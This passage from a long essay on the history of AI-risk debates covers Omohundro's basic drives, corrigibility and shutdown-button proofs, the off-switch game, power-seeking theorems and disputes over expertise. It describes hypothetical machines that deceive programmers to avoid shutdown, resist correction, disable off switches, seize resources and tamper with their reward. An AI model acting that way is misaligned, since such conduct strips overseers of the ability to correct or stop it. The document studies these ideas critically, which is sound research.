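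The argument was now hard to dismiss as science fiction, and some people who worked on AI set the book aside as philosophy instead. This contrast between science and philosophy had already appeared in the replies to Chalmers. Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offered "some reality checks" from a neuroscientist against his "elegant" philosophical arguments. She presented science much as Tyndall had to the clergy, as the side that looks at the facts. Philosophy is a more natural contrast to science than fiction is, because philosophers, unlike novelists, claim to describe the real world.

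The complaint is reasonable when people mean that a particular premise, such as the proportionality thesis, needs evidence that careful definition can't supply. When they mean only that the author has never built an AI system, they are judging the claim by its source, and the commentaries on Chalmers suggest that this is a poor guide. None of the four contributors whom Chalmers counted as wholehearted supporters of the singularity was a philosopher. Three were on his list of AI researchers (Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Kurzweil), and the fourth was a physicist. Schmidhuber told Chalmers to stop discussing the matter so abstractly, because AI research was nearly there.

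## Formal arguments: from basic drives to theorems about power

While Chalmers and Bostrom were addressing philosophers, other people tried to turn the same warnings into mathematical proofs, which readers can check even if they distrust philosophical arguments about superintelligence. They started from an informal argument about a chess-playing robot.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk in Memphis at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that a machine with a harmless goal may still do harm. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

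In the transcript of *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) began with self-improvement. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess would play better from then on if it made its own software learn faster, so it has a strong reason to change that software. But a careless change could alter its goal, so it also has reason to work out exactly what that goal is and write it down as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number.

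Omohundro supported this step with a theorem from economics. An agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep driving in circles without ending up better off. Competitors exploit only the irrational habits they have noticed, but a machine that could inspect itself would have reason to remove every such habit it could easily fix.

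The other drives, which Bostrom later generalized, give the robot reason to stop anyone from unplugging it or changing its goal, and to acquire computers and energy no matter who owns them. Omohundro concluded that it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He did not think designers could solve the problem by forbidding self-modification, because the robot might build another machine to make the changes for it.

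The conclusion about unplugging is convincing for a machine that pursues one goal without limit and understands what a plug does. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so it has no reason to resist being unplugged. Omohundro's claim that almost every sufficiently powerful system would come to resemble his robot is harder to accept. The economic theorem also rules out less behavior than it seems to. A person who enjoys driving gets what he wants from the loop through Memphis, New York and Chicago, so nobody can call his behavior irrational without knowing what he cares about.

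Critics disputed the argument in different ways. Mark Waser accepted Omohundro's method but derived a different drive, arguing in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to become ethical because cooperation is useful for almost any goal. A 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a Utrecht University project, associated the idea with fantasy in its title, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*.

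Omohundro's publisher did not help him escape that label. To promote a later journal paper of his on the chess robot, Taylor & Francis issued a press release, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, that compared the danger to "a plot from The Terminator movie". The publisher also commissioned a comic strip to accompany a new Terminator film, which Omohundro (2015) shared on his website in *Taylor & Francis comic strip*.

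### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) first explained that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference the month before, and that the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations.

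The choice of a new name had more to do with respectability. According to MIRI's market research, researchers might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". The institute pointed out that universities give their laboratories very general names. A supporter who commented on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was glad that newcomers would no longer start with "all kinds of weird initial associations", though the institute itself did not say that the word "singularity" embarrassed anyone.

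The institute, which had spent much of its effort on public outreach, also announced in a strategy post that it would now concentrate on mathematics (MIRI, 2013). Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up outreach, with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". Research on long-term strategy struggled to attract academics because it was speculative and depended on assumptions many of them did not share. A mathematician, by contrast, could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and might enjoy working on it without thinking it important for society. MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours.

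Organizations seldom write down such motives, so MIRI's post is unusually good evidence that proponents chose mathematics partly for its standing. MIRI had other reasons too. It thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else on the technical side of the subject, and it had trouble hiring good strategy researchers. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser said MIRI had to start making technical progress "since no one else will". He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work.

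The program started small, with four people at the first workshop, in November 2012, and twelve at the second. MIRI expected each later workshop to cost about $5,000. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reported that the institute had published roughly as much technical research that year as in all earlier years combined. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* warned that people seem much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into engineering.

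### The shutdown button

According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, one question on the institute's new agenda was how to ensure that a machine would help its programmers correct their mistakes. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They presented the paper in Austin at a workshop of AAAI. Six years earlier, a panel of the same society had attributed fears about losing control of machines mainly to lay people.

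Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, a machine with a shutdown button. They wanted the machine to shut down when someone pressed the button, and to have no reason to prevent or cause a press. Any machines it built should obey the button too. Otherwise, the original machine should pursue its normal goal.

An obvious design is to score the machine on its normal goal if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing how many points a shutdown should earn. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the chance of a press is 50 percent. For 1 point of lost work, the machine can hide its mistakes and lower that chance to 10 percent, or alarm its programmers and raise it to 90 percent. Its expected scores are:

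| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Hide mistakes | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

A machine that gets too little reward for shutting down does best by deceiving its programmers so that they don't shut it down. If the reward is too large, it does best by frightening them into shutting it down. It leaves them alone only when the reward is between these extremes. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise more generally.

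A fixed reward for shutting down is not enough, because the value of normal work changes. A machine that had just won a lottery, for example, would have more to lose from a shutdown. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed a correction that keeps shutdown and normal work equally valuable to the machine, by giving it in a shutdown whatever reward it would otherwise have expected. Soares and colleagues proved that a machine with a version of this correction shuts down on command and will not give up any of its normal work merely to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed.

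But they also proved that such a machine will not give up anything to keep its shutdown system working. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it won't accept even a tiny delay to add a feature that stops the machinery when someone presses the button, because the compensation cancels whatever it would lose by leaving the feature out.

The compensation rule, meant to make the machine indifferent to the button, also gives it a reason to press the button after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points to the machine on heads and nothing on tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10. The compensation then gives it 10 points on tails too.

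Soares and colleagues concluded that even this simple problem remained "wide-open". They had shown that one family of designs fails, but had not proved that every powerful machine would resist shutdown. They said the eventual solution would probably look nothing like their framework.

Philosophers have since tried other approaches. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed giving a machine the goal of being shut down, so that it would turn itself off if it ever gained control of its off-button. But a machine with this goal that can't reach the button may do harm to make people press it, as the last row of the table shows. Goldstein treats this objection, from Soares and colleagues, as the major challenge to the proposal.

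### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They made the machine uncertain about its goal instead of adjusting the reward it gets from a shutdown. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is, so the human's decision to switch it off is evidence that its plan was bad.

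The robot in the game has three choices. It can carry out its plan at once, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can show the human the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks that its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which and decides accordingly. The three choices are worth:

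Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch itself off: 0

Defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed a game in which a robot's only aim is to fulfill a human's wishes. They proved that the robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better whenever it thinks its plan could be either good or bad. Deferring gives the robot information about the human's wishes, because the human lets a good plan through and stops a bad one.

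The result depends on the human's decision being related to the value of the plan. If the switch were triggered by something unrelated to the plan, such as lightning, the robot would learn nothing about the plan from being switched off and would have no reason to wait.

People make mistakes, though. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth:

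0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*

If the human errs 10 percent of the time, the value of deferring falls from 6 to 4.6. At 25 percent it falls to 2.5, and above about 43 percent it is negative, so the robot does better to switch itself off.

That robot is still fairly safe because it gives up on its plan, but a more confident robot is not. Suppose it believes the plan is good with probability 0.95. Acting at once is then worth 8.5, and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. If the human errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 8.45, so the robot does slightly better by disabling the switch.

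If a robot is certain of what a human wants, it has no reason to defer to that human unless the human is perfectly rational. Not deferring may be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain would reason the same way about its engineers.

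In their own treatment of error, they assumed that people make more mistakes when less is at stake and that the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve. The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is then:

advantage = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the plan's average value and σ² is the variance, a measure of the robot's uncertainty. *r* measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's real value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes deferring more attractive, provided the human's decisions reflect the plan's real value.

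A robot with no idea what people want is not much use to them, so a designer shouldn't make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that uncertainty beyond what the evidence warrants reduces the robot's value to the human. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The game appeared in 2017 at IJCAI, a major AI conference, and others soon tested its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both were "typically not realistic". Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built examples in which programmers misdescribe the possible goals. The robot can then be uncertain among several wrong goals and lose its reason to obey a shutdown command.

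Soares and colleagues gave an example of this in 2015. Programmers tell a machine to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect it to stop if they say they are dissatisfied. The machine is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and would try to learn the answer, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limit of their game, which is that the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. The human may also know less about the situation than the robot does, a possibility that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines. A perfectly rational person with poor information can stop a good plan, and in the arithmetic above this counts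 as human error.

The game shows that resistance to shutdown is not inevitable, even for a machine that maximizes utility. It doesn't provide a method for building a machine with the right uncertainty.

### Counting the ways to avoid shutdown

Others tried to prove Omohundro's claim directly. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) described a universe divided into regions, with an agent that does not care what happens in one of them. They showed that the agent still has reason to take resources from that region, although some people had argued that it would leave the region alone. It has reason to do so whenever it gains more resources than it uses to get them, as it eventually would by building solar panels. It would trade with the region's inhabitants only as long as it gained more by trading than by using force.

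They admitted that the theorems were not difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already agreed with Omohundro. The model also assumes from the start that the agent has a goal and can plan. But it makes clear that anyone who expects a powerful machine to leave people alone must identify a reason for it to do so, such as a goal that includes them or great difficulty in taking what they have.

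Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked what is optimal for most reward functions, rather than for one in particular.

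Suppose that an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to a single end state, such as being switched off, and the right branch leads to a choice of three. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches and cares only about its average reward over the long run. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state has the same chance of being the best:

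P(best end state is on the left) = 1/4

P(best end state is on the right) = 3/4

So going right is optimal three times in four, although nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the best value the agent can achieve from a given state, averaged over the possible rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right.

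The theorem does not require random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and the largest is on the right in 18 of them. In general, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger set as favor the smaller one, given some conditions on how the sets overlap. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by the ghosts is stuck on the final screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes, so most reward functions favor staying alive.

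This is not true by definition, because seeking power can be a detour from an agent's goal. Turner and colleagues described a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another but is optimal only a third of the time.

### Objections to the power theorem

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about rewards. The proof counts rearrangements of a reward function, giving a carefully designed function the same weight as one with the same numbers shuffled. Engineers, however, choose reward functions deliberately. If they make shutdown the best outcome, a machine with an optimal policy will shut down, which is consistent with the theorem. Turner and colleagues conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking.

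The count also depends on how the modeler describes the world. Suppose the three end states on the right differ only in where the robot parks. If the modeler treats them as one state, the probability that going right is optimal falls from three-quarters to one-half. A defender can plausibly answer that staying on leaves more outcomes open than being off, but that answer depends on a judgment about which differences matter, and the proof does not supply that judgment.

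Critics have also pointed out that trained systems don't follow optimal policies. No computer could calculate the best action for every real-world situation, and training only makes a system tend to earn more reward in the situations it encounters. Similarly, a strong human chess player uses a different ability from a player who has memorized the perfect move for every position. Turner and colleagues accepted that trained policies are rarely optimal, but expected their main conclusions to generalize.

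Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to provide that generalization in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose a program reaches the best of the four end states 70 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It ends up on the right three times in four, even though it is far from optimal. A program that always goes left, whatever the reward, is not retargetable, so the result doesn't cover it.

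This answers the complaint about perfection well, and Turner and Tadepalli applied it to systems that learn from their environment. But somebody still has to show that a particular training method is retargetable in the required sense. Turner's longer work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Experiments have to test whether and how far they do so, and machine-learning researchers later began to run them.

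Turner came to distrust how people read the 2021 paper. On his website, where he writes as TurnTrout, he calls the study of optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He thinks the later paper is better for explaining the concern to machine-learning researchers, because it at least has a chance of applying to realistic systems.

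"Power" also has a much milder meaning in the theorem than usual. Turner and colleagues noted that an agent moving through a room would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would leave the agent fewer options. Under their definition, avoiding the vase counts as seeking power. They said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad examines what these results imply about whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. There is a large gap between the theorems and that conclusion. An agent that prefers three end states to one has a reason to avoid an off switch, but it may be unable to, and if it succeeds, it may need nothing from anyone afterward. A forecast of catastrophe needs evidence about what machines will be able to do, how soon, and whether people could stop them,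 and the model includes none of this. Turner and colleagues themselves wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### Mathematics and the boundary

Benson-Tilsen and Soares called earlier versions of Omohundro's claim "purely philosophical" and offered to put "mathematical weight" behind it. They used mathematics to place their work above informal argument, much as Tyndall had used theory to place science above engineering. Some of Bostrom's critics had drawn a similar line between mathematics and philosophy, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares belonged to the group that worried about superintelligence, and those critics did not.

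In a 2019 article, "Don't fear the Terminator", Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued that people who expect machines to seek power are imagining them as human. Turner and colleagues replied with a mathematical argument that the tendency to seek power comes from symmetries in the environment. This answers the charge as LeCun and Zador stated it, because the agent that goes right in the example has no human traits. They could still say that nobody will build such an agent.

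Stating the argument formally made it publishable in venues where it had rarely appeared. A NeurIPS reviewer could check the proof without deciding whether superintelligence was near, which made it easier to avoid a reputation trap. Acceptance there is evidence that reviewers found the result correct and interesting, but we cannot infer from it how many of them shared the underlying worry.

Mathematics also improved the argument by making its assumptions explicit. Critics of Omohundro had to guess what he was assuming, whereas critics of the off-switch game or the power theorem can name the assumption they reject. But a proof makes its conclusion only as certain as its assumptions. Nobody disputes that if four outcomes are equally likely to be best, there is a three-in-four chance that the best one is among any given three. People disagree about whether future machines will resemble the agent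 in the example, and researchers can't settle that by proving more theorems about the agent.

MIRI had turned to mathematics partly to interest academics. By 2024 it wanted to persuade governments to reach an international agreement on AI, and according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

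## The dispute of 2014 to 2016 over who counts as an expert

Before 2014, few people outside philosophy departments and small institutes had followed the arguments about superintelligence. That year, newspapers reported warnings about it from some very famous people. Much of the response was about whether these people knew enough about AI to be worth listening to.

On May 1, 2014, the *Independent*, a British newspaper, published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) took *Transcendence*, a film about AI then in cinemas, as their starting point. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" was tempting but could be "our worst mistake in history". They repeated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and complained that almost nobody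 was preparing for one. They compared this to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and promising only to leave the lights on. They knew of little serious research on the subject outside four nonprofit institutes. Three of the authors, including Russell, advised one of these institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

The headline began with Hawking's name and mentioned none of the others. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, drew even more attention by comparing AI to a demon. Bill Gates said he was concerned too.

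### "Those of us shipping AI technology"

*Popular Science* answered with an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better". Its author wrote that "genuine" AI researchers, the ones who struggle to make systems work at all, were not worried about superintelligence. In February 2015 a reporter interviewed Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, worked on it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. The interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, describes Musk and Hawking as people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Those are the reporter's words, but Ng made a similar distinction when he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no path for their software to "turn evil".

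Ng then said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, a remark that people still quote. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he did not know how to work on it productively now.

When Ng spoke for people who ship products, he was appealing to practical experience, as Hamilton had when he asked which "practical anatomist" would vouch for phrenology. But his comparison with Mars addressed the warning itself, and he gave a reason for it. Translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated worse than people. Ng concluded that the brain must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new ideas. This was a fair reason to doubt that the methods of 2015 would soon reach human level,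 but a poor one for saying "hundreds of years", because nobody knows how long new ideas will take. He also spoke of machines becoming evil or sentient, which Bostrom's argument does not require.

Ng later softened his position. At a symposium during NIPS, the machine-learning conference, in December 2015, he compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri instead of Mars, but said that somebody should be doing long-term safety research, even if it did not appeal to him. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reported his main argument, that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead. Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knows nothing about the world after five years cannot rule out human-level AI in twenty. Shanahan's logic was right, and it applies equally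 to anyone who is confident that human-level AI is close. By the following March Ng was using the Mars comparison again, according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

In May 2015 the blog Slate Star Codex published *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed AI researchers who took the risk seriously and described how the objection had changed since 2007. At first people said that only cranks on the internet believed in the danger. After Hawking and Gates spoke up, they said that a few academics and businesspeople might believe in it, but never real experts. The list included Russell, McAllester, Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards.

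The list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried, but it cannot show how common the worry was, because the blogger chose people for their views. Articles on the other side had the same problem, since they kept quoting Ng and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

LeCun's position was more complicated than those articles suggested. He called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", but also said people should think about even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising and design precautions. In 2013 he had written that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades" and had to stop. That is better evidence of a wish to protect the field than anything Baum found, because a leading researcher stated the worry himself. But LeCun was complaining about exaggeration in general, and nothing suggests that he privately believed in a danger he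 publicly played down.

### Russell and the textbook

Stuart Russell was clearly an insider. He was a professor at Berkeley, and with Peter Norvig of Google he had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at about 1,200 universities. Many of the "genuine" researchers who were said to know better had presumably learned the subject from it.

Russell argued that AI is likely to succeed, that unlimited success brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, and that researchers should therefore ask what they can do now to improve the odds. He compared the problem to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers regard as a central part of their own work. If the comparison holds, controlling AI is a job for AI researchers, not for philosophers or futurists. He also liked to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard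 thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This single example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but not how often that happens.

Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". A reputation trap would produce this kind of gap between public and private views. But Russell did not name these people, and he was trying to win the field over, so he had reason to notice agreement.

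A machine-learning researcher could still discount Russell as a member of an older school that designed agents around logic, probability and planning, while the recent successes came from neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Critics who said so in print are hard to find, so the reaction may have been rare or confined to conversation. Discounting him this way would have been only partly fair. A biography in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists machine learning first among his interests, and in 2000 he had written a paper with Ng himself on how a machine could infer what someone wants by watching them. But neural networks were not his specialty. Regardless of Russell's age or training, someone could reasonably ask whether arguments about agents with explicit goals would apply to neural networks.

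### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute was a new nonprofit, led by Tegmark, that worked on large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and people who worried about superintelligence for a conference in San Juan. The institute, Jaan Tallinn and CSER paid for the conference. The organizers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to repeat others' remarks without permission.

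Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, were on the organizing committee with Russell, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, took part. The program in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk as speakers and Vinge and Yudkowsky among the panelists. Six years earlier, a panel of AI researchers had assessed Vinge's ideas without him. The best-known skeptics seem to have stayed away, since the caption of the group photograph does not list Ng, LeCun or Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

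The participants helped to draft an open letter. Just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by January 11, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it, and the number of signatories later passed 8,000. They agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that it was worth studying how to gain its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

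The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention an intelligence explosion, superintelligence or extinction, so nobody had to believe in an intelligence explosion to sign it. LeCun and Etzioni signed, as did Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, also signed, so it is hard to attribute the letter to an older school. Reporters still read it as a warning. CIO reported in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* that the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control".

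The longer document attached to the letter went further. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sorted technical research under four headings and used the same four for the near and the distant future:

| Heading | Near-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proving properties of a self-driving car's software | Proving that a system stays safe after repeatedly rewriting itself |
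| Validity: is the specification what people want? | A vacuum robot that dumps its dirt and collects it again, because its goal is to collect dirt | A capable system that manipulates its own reward signal |
| Security: can outsiders misuse it? | Hackers who exploit flaws in the software | Containing a system that may itself cause harm |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Passing control between a car and its driver | Building a machine that does not resist shutdown |

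Under validity, the short-term and long-term problems are closely connected. The vacuum robot and the system that tampers with its reward both do well on the measure their designers chose and badly at what the designers wanted. Under control, the connection is looser. A car that hands over to its driver badly has a design fault, but it is not resisting the handover. The long-term problem arises only if Omohundro was right that machines will have reason to resist, so a researcher could spend a whole career on the short-term problem and think the long-term one imaginary.

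Russell and colleagues justified the long-term research with an argument much like Price's. They held that a "non-negligible" chance of building human-level machines was reason enough, just as people insure a house that will probably not burn down. They also presented their agenda as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work. They quoted the panel's interim report, including its skepticism about an intelligence explosion, but left out the sentence that attributed radical views to futurists and science-fiction authors. On near-term safety, they quoted a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

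The signatories called work on the effects of AI "a significant expansion of the field of AI itself". It was also expansion in Gieryn's sense, because AI researchers were claiming questions that had belonged to philosophers and to small institutes like MIRI. They did not exclude those people, and cited several of them. Some critics called the agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues "vigorously" rejected that label and wrote that AI researchers had a duty to make sure the technology's effects were good.

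Within days, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and in July 2015 the institute divided about $7 million among 37 teams. The grants made AI safety a more respectable subject for university researchers to work on. They also gave researchers a reason to describe existing work as safety research, much as scientists had started to call their work nanotechnology when governments began to fund it.

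### Selman on why opinion changed

Selman had helped write the AAAI panel's skeptical summary. In the slides for his Puerto Rico talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency in 2009. Its members had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He thought that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

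Selman's main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. For decades, researchers had built programs that could reason, search and plan, assuming that somebody would supply a description of the surroundings. In his view, even Stanley, a famous self-driving car from 2005, had driven "blind". Once a program could interpret camera images, researchers could connect it to those older methods. The neural networks that made this possible were based on ideas from the mid-1980s and had needed far more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

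His account supports the view that researchers had been skeptical because progress was slow, since he said they changed their minds when the systems improved. He mentioned commercial investment as a cause of faster progress, but did not suggest that it made researchers feel freer to speak. But people who had once kept quiet to protect their funding might not say so in a talk, and he gave no figures for how many had changed their minds. Krueger's memory that open mockery had mostly stopped by about 2016 fits either explanation.

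Better computer vision, like the slow progress before it, was evidence mainly about when human-level AI might arrive. Selman was cautious even about the timing and listed what machines still lacked, such as common sense. If a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", a person knows at once that "it" means the table, but programs of the time could not work that out.

Selman found no consensus on what to do. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 could contain dangerous experiments, but techniques like face recognition already had many uses and would be hard to restrict. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, and his slide credited "Friendly AI by design" to Russell. Yudkowsky, who had been calling for friendly AI for years, was on the panel in the same session. The idea may have sounded better coming from a Berkeley professor, but the slide is only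 weak evidence of this, since Selman may have meant a specific proposal of Russell's.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni thought that Bostrom had relied on surveys of the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 percent:

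| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5 percent of the Fellows as agreeing with him. According to the article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" considered AI a threat to humanity.

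Russell had been one of the 54 who answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, wrote a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat to humanity, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, more than half of the most cited authors who replied had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 percent or more. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close, and thought his respondents' dates were too early. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change if its worst effects were more than 25 years away.

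They were right that the poll did not support the subtitle. It showed that few of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence by about 2041, which is evidence against claims that it was imminent. It did not measure how sure the Fellows were. A Fellow who saw a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who saw no chance could both have ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni also did not ask the 20 Fellows who answered "never" for their reasons. They may have thought superintelligence was impossible or expected people to decide against building it.

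Dafoe and Russell overstated their case. The survey they preferred had reached only a small number of the most cited authors and had missed skeptics who, like Dreyfus, declined to answer. They also called Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's, but a quarter of the Fellows had answered "never", a view that the medians in the earlier survey do not reflect. A survey could show at most that informed people took the danger seriously, not that the danger was real, but that would be enough to refute the claim that only outsiders were worried.

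Choosing whom to survey was a way of drawing the boundary. Etzioni asked people whom the profession had honored, while Müller and Bostrom had included people who went to conferences on general intelligence. Dafoe later helped run AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which used neither kind of sample. According to Slate Star Codex, the organizers wrote to 1,634 researchers at major AI conferences and received 352 replies, a fairly good cross-section of the field.

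Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell called the article an ad hominem attack, and Etzioni apologized to Bostrom for the quotation. He maintained that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data.

### Stanford's hundred-year study

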